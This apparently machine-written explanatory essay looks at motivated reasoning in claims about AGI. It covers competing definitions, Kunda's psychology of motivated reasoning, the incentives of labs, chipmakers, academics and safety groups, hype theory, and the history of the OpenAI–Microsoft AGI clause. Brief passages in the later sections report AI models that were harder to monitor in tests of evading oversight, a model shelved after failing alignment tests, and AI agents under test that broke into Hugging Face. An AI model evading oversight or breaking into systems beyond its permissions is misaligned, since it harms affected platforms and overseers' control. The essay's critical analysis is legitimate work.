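# Motivated reasoning in claims about emergent abilities and progress toward AGI

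## What would make a claim about AI progress motivated?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work, though researchers have never agreed on a definition. Companies that build AI systems attract money, staff and attention partly through what they say about how close AGI is, and many of their employees hoped for AGI long before they took these jobs. Listeners therefore often suspect that interests and hopes shape claims about AI progress. Psychologists use the term "motivated reasoning" for the sincere form of this, in which wanting a particular conclusion biases people's thinking without their noticing.

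On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. He meant GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI had released three days earlier after training it on 100,000 Nvidia chips. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) collected the responses. The head of a cryptocurrency firm called Huang the "most credible referee". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He plainly did, as Nvidia had just reported $96 billion in quarterly revenue.

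People tend to respond to large AI announcements by saying that the speakers are selling something, or that they know more than we do because they supply the laboratories or use new models before the public can. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers saw the AI companies' predictions as marketing spin that helped to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. The two responses can both be true of the same person, so to judge whether a claim is motivated, we need to look at what the person claimed and how an interest might have influenced it.

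### What the speaker might mean by AGI

The term "AGI" predates the money invested in it. Mark Gubrud first used it in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it again independently in 2001 for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*). Definitions have multiplied since, and most in use today are of three kinds.

Economic definitions of AGI are based on the work a system can do. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Huang accepted a much looser economic test in March 2026, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked how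 long it would be before AI could start a technology company and grow it to $1 billion in value. Huang thought it already could. Fortune (2026) reported that he then added that Fridman had said a billion and "you didn't say forever".

Cognitive definitions compare a system with a human mind. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by thirty-three researchers, requires an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It uses a model of human abilities from intelligence testing to score AI systems from 0% to 100%, with AGI at 100%. Burnell and colleagues, working at Google DeepMind, prefer a profile across ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. They compare systems with adults who have at least finished secondary school. A system that beats the median person on all ten faculties matches at least half of that group. A serious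 weakness in even one faculty would probably leave it unable to do some things that most people can.

Morris and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, proposed a third approach, which replaces the single threshold with levels based on how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. According to the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues placed the systems of about 2024 below all of these, at "Emerging". Under this scheme, a claim that AGI has arrived is incomplete unless it specifies a level.

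Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition chosen. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used several families of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under a definition based on task performance, but failed under one drawn from intelligence testing and another that measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. It could not be judged under the economic definition for lack of evidence about replaced labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 that newer models have made outdated, so the individual verdicts are less durable than the finding that they vary with the definition.

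Experts disagree just as widely. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser spoke to Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. He and Peter Norvig argued this in 2023, reasoning that the models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. They were appealing to emergence, which generally means that a whole has properties its parts lack. A traffic jam, for example, has its own length and speed, which no single car has. In AI, people use the word loosely for skills that appear in a model without direct training, and researchers dispute the stricter definitions.

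### How a wish gets into an honest argument

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda's review of decades of experiments, gives the standard account of motivated reasoning. It distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants one particular answer. Expecting to justify a judgment to others, for example, encourages an accuracy goal. People who expect this rely less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, although in some of the experiments the effect appeared only when they were told before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgments.

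A directional goal works through ordinary thinking. Someone who wants a particular conclusion searches memory for facts and rules that favour it, and combines them into new theories that support it. The inquiry feels fair to them, and they do not notice that wanting the opposite conclusion would have led them to different facts.

Motivated reasoning has a limit, though, which popular accounts tend to leave out. People try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and if they cannot, they give up the conclusion. In one of Kunda's studies, participants watched a man get a perfect score in a history quiz. Those who expected to play against him rated his ability lower than those who expected to be his partner, but even his future opponents, having seen his score, rated him above average.

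In Kunda's best-known experiment on motivated reasoning, from 1987, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. An existing belief that coffee is harmless could explain this, but men who consumed a lot of caffeine presumably shared that belief, and the difference did not appear among men. Nor did it appear among women when the article described the health risks as minor. The people who doubted the article were the ones who stood to suffer if it was true. The design is weakened by the fact that the women chose their own coffee habits rather than being assigned them, and Kunda claims only that the result makes a stronger case than earlier studies had.

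The experiment works because the men serve as a comparison group, and claims about AI rarely come with an equivalent. An OpenAI engineer who dismisses a critical study may be protecting the value of her shares, or she may have seen internal results that make the study implausible. Kunda raises the same difficulty about an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment each found more fault with the study that went against them. Their prior beliefs could explain this even if they had no wish to reach a particular conclusion. To separate the two explanations in AI, one would want to compare the engineer with people who have the same information but no shares, and there are few of them.

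Kunda's review also reports that people tend to rate themselves above average, especially on vague traits such as sensitivity, where each can choose the meaning that suits them. The tendency shrinks when they are given a specific definition. "AGI" is also a very vague term, which lets people choose a definition that suits their claim. Huang's test in March was a billion-dollar company, but his announcement in September didn't mention it. Sceptics have the same freedom. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* complains that Marcus helped to develop one definition and then moved the debate to a list of ten requirements, several of which look more like superintelligence. One requirement is an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could write.

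### Four routes from an interest to a public claim

An interest can shape what the public hears by biasing what people sincerely believe. It can also affect who joins the field and which results are made public, without changing anyone's mind. Or a speaker may knowingly exaggerate to sell something. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, finds several of these at work in AI research, where funders who expect quick returns reward people for exaggerating the speed and novelty of their work. Distinguishing these routes is useful because they should leave different evidence.

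People with a sincere bias have talked themselves into a belief, so they say the same thing in private as in public and act on it with their own money. Their mistakes tend to favor their interests, but only as far as they can stretch the evidence to support them. They question a bad test result harder than a good one. The strongest sign of this bias would be a belief that changes when the person's stake in it changes, even though the evidence is the same.

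People who expect AGI soon are more likely to want a job building it. Their belief comes before the salary and should outlast it. Some of the field's pioneers are examples. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, if you talked about building real thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase", so nobody took up that opinion for the pay. This kind of selection still weakens agreement as evidence. If a company hires people who already expect AGI, finding that a thousand of its employees expect it adds little to finding that one does.

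Motivated reasoning can affect which results a company publishes, even when every statement it makes is true. Suppose a company runs twenty tests and announces the six that went well. Its published results will cluster on the favourable side, and outsiders who run all twenty tests will find a lower average. A milder version is to publish all the results but emphasise the favourable ones. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of tasks meant to test reasoning in unfamiliar situations, Astra scored 99.9% with an enhanced set of supporting tools and 66% with the standard set (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that the benchmark was "now saturated", which fits the first score much better than the second. Either score was real progress over the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous best model.

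A claim is **deliberate salesmanship** when the speaker does not believe it or does not care whether it is true. Thais gives the example of the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on an image-recognition benchmark to get better numbers for its marketing. Signs of salesmanship would include a gap between what people say in public and what they write to colleagues, and claims that grow stronger before a share sale and weaker in documents with legal force. The Astra launch had a roughly similar gap. Brockman told reporters that "for me personally, I do think we're there", while OpenAI's official documentation on the model, as NDTV (2026) noted, contained no formal declaration of AGI. But the gap could also be innocent, since a company whose leaders disagreed about the term "AGI" would look much the same from outside. Brockman presented the claim as his own view and, according to Axios in *"Welcome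 to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

These traces can also fade over time, because people can come to believe what they sell. Kunda discusses a 1959 experiment in which Festinger and Carlsmith got people to describe a boring task as enjoyable and exciting. Those people later rated the task at 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with a starting attitude of about −0.45. An executive who has given the same pitch for ten years may well believe it by now, in which case his private messages would match it.

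### When a motive is relevant

Even if someone proved one of these routes in Huang's case, his claim could still be true. Assuming that a belief's origin settles whether it is correct is called the genetic fallacy. Kunda's heavy coffee drinkers had a motive to doubt the article, but their motive doesn't affect whether caffeine harms women.

Critics of the Astra announcement questioned both OpenAI's motives and the claim itself, often in the same interview. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. He also confidently predicted that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Anyone with access to Astra can test that prediction, and a failure would count against the claim no matter who had predicted it. The fundraising point is a reason not to take OpenAI's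 word, but it isn't evidence about what Astra can do. Marcus's best reply to Huang also addressed the claim itself. Forrester quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

A speaker's motives matter when we have to rely on their word. A company's finances matter a good deal when it makes claims about models that nobody outside has used, about internal tests, or about the future, which no one can check yet. They do not matter when it publishes a proof that a computer can check. Our dependence on the speaker can also change quickly. On launch day OpenAI gave Astra only to a limited set of organisations, and Brockman declined to explain to reporters how the US government had tested it beforehand, so most people had little to go on except OpenAI's account. Two weeks later Goertzel had used the model himself and could form a view that others might dispute but that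 did not depend on OpenAI's word. He told Musser that the model did only what he could do on his own, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

Even after everyone has access, a claim about AGI still requires trust in the choice of definition. Aguilera Briones argues that a definition from a party that profits from the verdict is less independent, though not false for that reason, much like a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. This seems right, so testing Astra more thoroughly cannot by itself settle whether Huang was entitled to make his announcement.

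Deciding how much to discount an interested speaker's claims is harder, but the discount should not apply to all of them. At the same launch, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. A company has little to gain from saying that about a product it is about to sell, so someone with only OpenAI's word to go on had better reason to believe it than to believe the news about AGI.

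## Who gains from saying that AGI is near, dangerous or far away?

In the autumn of 2026, several critics argued that warnings about AI are a form of advertising, since a technology powerful enough to end humanity must also be worth a lot of money. If they are right, an AI company can profit from warning that its product is dangerous as well as from boasting about it. Sceptics and safety campaigners have interests too, and comparing all these interests means looking at what each group receives.

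### The rewards on each side

Company leaders have the most at stake. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Anthropic (2026) had announced a valuation of $965 billion in May. The public offering and a private placement alongside it raised about $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

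Much of that price depends on what investors expect AI to become. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. At that quarter's pace, investors paid about 22 times Anthropic's annual revenue, and the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was last seeking is about 31 times its own. Both companies were growing by roughly half every quarter, which gave investors some reason for optimism. But if investors came to expect progress to stall, the companies could lose hundreds of billions of dollars in market value. Even a routine statistic can come from someone with a stake, as when Pejic credits Anthropic with 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to language models, a figure from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic.

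Talk of AGI helps companies in other ways. It appeals to recruits who are already optimistic about the technology, as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge described in Barfield's *Startups and academics clash* (2025). Until April 2026, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also tied some rights and payments to the arrival of AGI. Talk of AGI can help in policy debates too. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It gives the example of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate impact of data centres by arguing that people won't organise themselves to solve climate change anyway, so AGI is the best hope.

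Chip makers profit whichever laboratory wins. In the quarter that included Huang's announcement about AGI, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres, more than double the year before. Nvidia gains if people believe that more computing power leads to AGI, but it would gain much less if they believed that AGI is coming but needs a new idea that runs on cheap hardware.

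Academics can gain from saying that AGI is near or that it is far away. Excitement about AGI brings them grants and citations, and sometimes access to computing power that their universities could not afford. Companies also fund some university research, and studies in medicine have linked industry funding to favourable findings. But professors who can't train the largest models will matter more to the field if AGI requires more than larger models. The AI Now Institute cites a 2025 survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Some of them may have hoped this was true, and the survey can't show how much their answers reflected that hope rather than their expertise.

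Safety organisations rely largely on donations from people who think AI is dangerous. Their finances may soon depend on AI companies as well. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders plan to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, and that staff pledges and a company fund could bring the total to $156 billion. The money is for philanthropy in general, but some will very likely go to AI safety. A charity that received some would be warning about AI while depending on the share price of a company that sells it.

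Writers who criticise AI or warn about it earn their living from audiences. In September 2026, the news site Zeteo ran two opposing essays on whether AI might kill everyone, and its editor urged readers to subscribe so that they could read both. Nate Soares, who wrote the worried essay, heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about AI smarter than people. He also co-wrote a book on the danger, which a host at the Carnegie Endowment called a "blockbuster". Paris Marx, who wrote the sceptical essay, hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*.

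These sums are tiny beside Nvidia's, but the amount of money is a poor measure of how strongly an interest biases someone. Huang could be wrong about AGI and remain rich, whereas someone who has spent twenty years telling readers that AGI is far away, or that it will be fatal, would lose much of their standing by saying otherwise.

### How one promise leads to another

Sociologists were studying this kind of pressure long before the current boom. Brown and Michael argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003) that many scientific ventures depend on expectations for momentum, especially before anyone has shown that the product is useful. Borup, Brown and colleagues wrote *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006) as the editorial for a journal issue on the subject. Harro van Lente, one of the co-authors, had worked out in the 1990s how a promise turns into an obligation.

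In van Lente's account, researchers begin with a broad promise, which wins them money and some protection from criticism while they work. Funders and future users then turn the promise into requirements the researchers are expected to meet, such as a working prototype by a certain date. If the researchers meet the requirement, their credibility grows and they can promise more. If they miss it, they have to explain the delay, change the goal or offer a new promise, because they still have to pay for staff and equipment. Nobody has to lie for this to happen, and some promises even help bring about what they predict, because the money they attract pays for the research.

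In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, a learning system designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and simulated on an IBM computer. After about fifty attempts, it had learned to tell left from right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the eventual machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. The same article gave a budget of $100,000 and a completion date about a year away.

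Rosenblatt's team did build a machine that could recognise simple shapes. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who favoured a rival approach to AI, published proofs of the limits of the simplest perceptrons, and interest in perceptrons fell. The 1958 coverage was hype, because the evidence was a computer that could tell left from right. Its promises still came partly true decades later, as today's neural networks, which descend from the perceptron, can talk, see and write.

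In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. The chess prediction took forty years to come true. Simon did have research to fund, but he seems to have believed what he said. Precise dates are a risky way to raise money, because funders can check them.

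Britain's Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's university research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research. His 1973 report found that AI had delivered far less than its researchers had promised. Programs that solved small puzzles failed on realistic problems because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. Funding for AI at most British universities then shrank. Lighthill also suggested that men might build robots to make up for being unable to bear children. He called this idea highly uncertain, and his criticism of the search methods did not depend on it.

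A decade later the US government spent about a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI. The AI Now Institute says the initiative failed even on its own terms and sees a lesson for the present, because the hoped-for advances depended on more computing power and data then, as they do now. But the comparison is imperfect, because customers paid Anthropic and OpenAI about $27 billion in a single quarter of 2026, so their products are hard to describe as mere promises. Much of the companies' valuation still rests on products that do not exist yet, including AGI.

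### Deep hype

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that hype about AGI doesn't follow the usual cycle. Ordinary hype briefly makes investors feel that an opportunity is about to close, and disappointment often follows. "Deep hype" lasts much longer because it rests on a promise that AGI will transform civilisation at some unspecified time in the future, when nobody making the promise today will have to account for it.

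Belsunces Gonçalves argues that the promise of AGI persists because it is uncertain what AGI is, when it might arrive and what it would be worth. People in the industry fill these gaps with "sociotechnical fictions", which are scenarios, metaphors and prototypes that make something nonexistent seem real. The public takes them more seriously than novels because they come from scientists and engineers. Venture capitalists then fund the attempt to build AGI. Their business is already to bet on companies without profits, and AGI lets them present an extreme financial risk as a duty to protect humanity's future.

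Belsunces Gonçalves compares AGI with insulin. A narrowly defined product like insulin either works or doesn't, and its promoters find it hard to recover from a failure. If nobody agrees on what AGI is, its promoters can miss a target and announce a new one. This comparison adds something to van Lente's cycle, which relies on funders turning a promise into a requirement they can check.

AGI companies have sometimes said that AGI is near or already here. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AGI could come as early as 2026, and OpenAI's president said in September 2026 that he thought it had arrived. Such claims can be checked sooner than distant forecasts, but the loose definition of AGI makes them hard to refute outright.

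Belsunces Gonçalves's theory gives no way to distinguish hype from an accurate long-range forecast. A 2015 prediction that AI would be writing much of the world's software within fifteen years would have been a grand, uncheckable claim that suited investors. Belsunces Gonçalves can call such claims exaggerated only by assuming that AGI isn't technically feasible, and that assumption has become much harder to defend since 2025.

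Critics also describe the politics differently. Belsunces Gonçalves groups "longtermists", who give great moral weight to the far future, with free-market technologists who want governments to stay out. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, makes nearly the opposite complaint in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, that companies training large models have used fear to push governments into regulating their competitors, especially those who give their models away.

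Scholars of hype also stand to gain. Belsunces Gonçalves's university in Barcelona hosted the first Hype Studies Conference in September 2025, and a new academic field does better if its subject turns out to matter. Hardly anyone would reject the theory for that reason, and no one should reject the claims of the people it describes just because they have an interest too.

### Salaries, shares and short timelines

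Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the AI safety organization MIRI, argued in her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam* that predictions of imminent AGI spread partly because they attract money. Entrepreneurs who are optimistic about their projects get more funding than those who aren't. She gave the example of Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who predicted in 2009 that he could simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union later funded a large project he led, but no such simulation appeared. Taylor argued that fear of a rival can also attract money, as when the US Air Force exaggerated the number of Soviet missiles to justify building more of its own.

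Taylor also described an organisation that believed AGI would probably come within twenty years but kept many of its reasons secret, because publishing them might help someone build it sooner. A group that sincerely feared AGI might well do this, but so might a group with no good reasons, and an outsider could not tell the two apart. Taylor expected readers to reply that they should judge the technical arguments and ignore the people making them. She answered that nobody can do this entirely alone, since we depend on other people even to find papers.

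That answer is right about forecasts that rest on private evidence. Taylor could not, however, measure how large the distortion was. Her argument gives a reason to expect that short timelines will receive more attention than they deserve, but it can't be used to work out the correct timeline. Twenty years to AGI also seems a much less extreme guess now than in 2019.

One reply is that people who warn about AI also get paid for it. This came up in an online argument about an essay by the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that works on making AI more capable. The founders had attacked Soares and MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's case for expecting AI to destroy humanity. One reader dismissed the essay as motivated reasoning because the founders stood to get rich from faster progress. Another pointed out that MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that the donations funding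 those salaries would probably stop if the two men announced that the risk was low.

Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he could earn as much elsewhere. OpenAI was offering starting salaries of $310,000 to $460,000, plus shares, for research on severe risks, while a successful Mechanize could make its founders billionaires. Matthew Barnett, one of those founders, replied that he had been publicly sceptical of the arguments about AI risk since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start a company. Yudkowsky said a donor had once given him cryptocurrency, partly so that he could afford to change his mind. He added that he had already changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001 he decided that powerful AI might be dangerous and told his main funder, who had been paying him to build it as fast as possible. In the early 2020s he moved MIRI from technical research towards warning the public.

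The most useful evidence in this exchange is that both men held their views before they had much money at stake, so pay is unlikely to have created the beliefs. Yudkowsky's first change of mind even put his funding at risk. Money, or the approval of friends and colleagues, may still have made the beliefs harder to give up since then. Barnett himself thinks that a person's social group usually matters more than money. If so, comparing salaries leaves out most of the pressure on both sides, and we can't tell from either man's history what he would do if the evidence turned against him now.

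### Do warnings sell AI?

Ng says that people who warn about AI can gain, among other things, press attention, the role of saviour and the interest of investors who reason that anything capable of destroying the world must be valuable. He adds that someone might start by saying something mildly worrying, receive praise, say something stronger, and then feel bound to stay consistent. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype".

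In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. It released only a small version, saying that people might use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. Other researchers complained that OpenAI was getting publicity for a model they couldn't examine. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in March, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in July.

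The timing of OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 looks suspicious, but it is weak evidence of insincerity by itself, since OpenAI needed money for computing power whether or not it was sincere. The warning was fairly easy to test. Two recent graduates published their own copy of the model in August, and in November OpenAI released the full version, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had been too worried about GPT-2, although later models did make fake text cheap and common.

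A dispute began in September 2026 when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that their staff sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by 2030, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon failed to say what anyone should do about it. Evan Hubinger, who remained at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%.

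Marx (2026) replied in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, the sceptical half of Zeteo's pair, that such stories generate press coverage and impress investors. Jones (2026) made a similar point in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, on a campaign website, noting that most companies would pay a high price for a tenth of the newspaper space that AI companies receive. Soares argued that the threat was real and that people should act on the warning signs immediately.

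Critics who call AI warnings advertising can mean that companies issue them in order to sell, or only that the warnings happen to help sales. Most make the second, weaker claim. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, thinks Coxon's warning helped to sell AI "intentional or not". Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), says he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. Neither critic accuses Coxon of lying, so his insistence that the warning was no stunt doesn't really answer them.

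The stronger claim is hard to apply to Coxon, who was attacking the companies he had left. It fits company leaders better. Shortly before ringing the opening bell on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei spoke of a "gigantic difference" between how AI would go if people paid little attention to safety and how it would go if they were obsessed with it. This warning is also a reason to buy from Anthropic, though Amodei may believe every word of it.

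If fear raises the price of AI companies, their valuations should show some sign of it. Anthropic's valuation rose by about 55% between May and November, a period that included Coxon's warning. But at the growth rate Pejic gives, its revenue would have more than doubled, which could explain the increase without fear. The share price is also ambiguous evidence. Anthropic's valuation was below the $2 trillion that some had expected, although Scripps News reported that the shares sold above the official price range. No similar company kept quiet about the dangers, so Anthropic can't be compared with one that did.

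The companies also had setbacks in the autumn. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In November California sued OpenAI because AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said that the investigation could be expensive and could change how it designs its models, Axios reported.

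These setbacks do not prove that warnings are bad for business. California sued over what OpenAI's agents had done, and might have sued even if nobody at the company had ever mentioned extinction. Still, a company that has spent years calling its technology dangerous will find it harder to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

Marx sees the story of AI agents running out of control as useful publicity, but one version of it is embarrassing for OpenAI. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that the agents "went rogue". They say OpenAI trained its models to be persistent, removed many of the safeguards and then left them running for weeks with too little supervision. They think the expectation of imminent AGI is baseless, so they have little sympathy for the industry's warnings, but on their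 account the incident shows OpenAI's carelessness more than the power of its models.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejected the prediction outright but welcomed Coxon's thread for showing what people at OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking. That seems fair, because a general warning from an insider does the companies little harm and suggests that their product is powerful. OpenAI gave up sales by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra while competitors kept selling, so that decision is better evidence that its staff had found a real problem.

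## Did talk of AGI change when the money attached to it changed?

From 2019 until April 2026, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft attached legal consequences to reaching AGI. If OpenAI reached it, Microsoft would lose rights to technology it had helped pay for. The two companies rewrote the AGI clause several times and then removed it. This makes the contract a rough natural experiment, because outsiders can check whether talk of AGI changed when the incentives did. If money alone drove that talk, OpenAI should have been keenest to announce AGI while doing so could free it from Microsoft.

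OpenAI never declared AGI while the clause was in force, but about four months after it ended, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought AGI had arrived.

### Who gained from the original clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the wording that the companies published from then on. OpenAI later said on its website that its board would decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licence would not cover the resulting system. The only published definition of AGI was the economic one in OpenAI's charter.

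On paper, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft stood to lose. The finance columnist Matt Levine joked in 2023 that OpenAI would build a benign superintelligence, hand its investors a cheque for their capped return, say "bye" and go back to helping humanity. In practice, OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and computers to train its next model, so an early declaration would have been very expensive. If OpenAI followed its self-interest, it would describe AGI as close enough to excite investors but not yet here.

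Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had become a competitor, tried to use the clause in February 2024. He sued, asking a court to find that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was already AGI and so fell outside Microsoft's licence. He cited a 2023 paper in which Microsoft researchers had called GPT-4 an early, still incomplete version of AGI. OpenAI told its staff that GPT-4 was not AGI. Musk and OpenAI each took the position that suited them, but the Microsoft researchers had made a claim that could hurt their employer if anyone with authority over the contract agreed with it.

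### A hundred billion dollars

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported the terms of an unpublished agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft had signed in 2023. Under the agreement, as Willison recounts, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

Microsoft gained most from this version. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year, so the test protected Microsoft's rights for a long time, however capable the models became. The wording required only the *ability* to earn the money, which left some room for dispute. Still, if the report was accurate, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, could say almost anything about AGI without affecting the contract.

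In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". This claim could impress investors, but it couldn't release OpenAI from its obligations. The next month Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that companies claiming AGI milestones for themselves were engaged in "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He preferred to look for a jump in economic growth. We would expect this answer given Microsoft's interests, although plenty of people with no stake in the company would agree with it.

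By August 2025 Altman sounded less enthusiastic about AGI. When OpenAI released GPT-5, he told reporters that the model still lacked something important, because it didn't go on learning after its release. He told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". OpenAI was then negotiating with Microsoft, whose consent it needed to reorganise its business, so Altman had a good reason to avoid a dispute about AGI. But GPT-5 had also disappointed many users, and Altman might have said the same things without any financial interest.

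### From an expert panel to no clause

Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms on 28 October 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Until then, Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its cloud service, Azure, remained the only one through which other businesses could build on OpenAI's models. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI could now become a for-profit business. It also said it would spend $250 billion on Azure (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*).

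The panel removed most of what OpenAI could gain by falsely claiming to have reached AGI. OpenAI still stood to gain from actually reaching it, because it could then sell through other clouds, but it would have to convince outsiders first. On the same day, Altman gave dates for two more specific goals: an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028. These are easier to check than AGI, and reaching them would not in itself have cost Microsoft anything.

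The best test of the financial explanation came in February 2026. Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and its cloud service was to become the only outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. Microsoft worried that OpenAI's plans with Amazon might violate the Azure contract. A declaration of AGI, if the panel had upheld it, would have solved much of this problem by ending Azure's exclusivity.

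OpenAI didn't try this. On 27 February it issued a joint statement with Microsoft saying that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, remained the same. The two companies then renegotiated their deal. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the Amazon plan was the immediate trigger and that Altman and Nadella negotiated the changes personally. OpenAI's executives may have expected the panel to turn them down, or been unwilling to fight a company that had invested $13 billion in theirs. Whatever the reason, OpenAI had a large financial motive to declare AGI but didn't do so when independent experts would have had to check the claim.

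Under the deal of 27 April 2026, OpenAI could sell through any cloud provider. Microsoft kept a licence through 2032, but it was no longer exclusive. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, and these payments were capped and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause had ended.

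Foley quotes two analysts who explained the deal without mentioning AGI. One thought neither company was clearly in the lead any more. The other thought Microsoft wanted to depend less on OpenAI and was working with Anthropic. AGI may have been a minor item in a negotiation about cloud computing.

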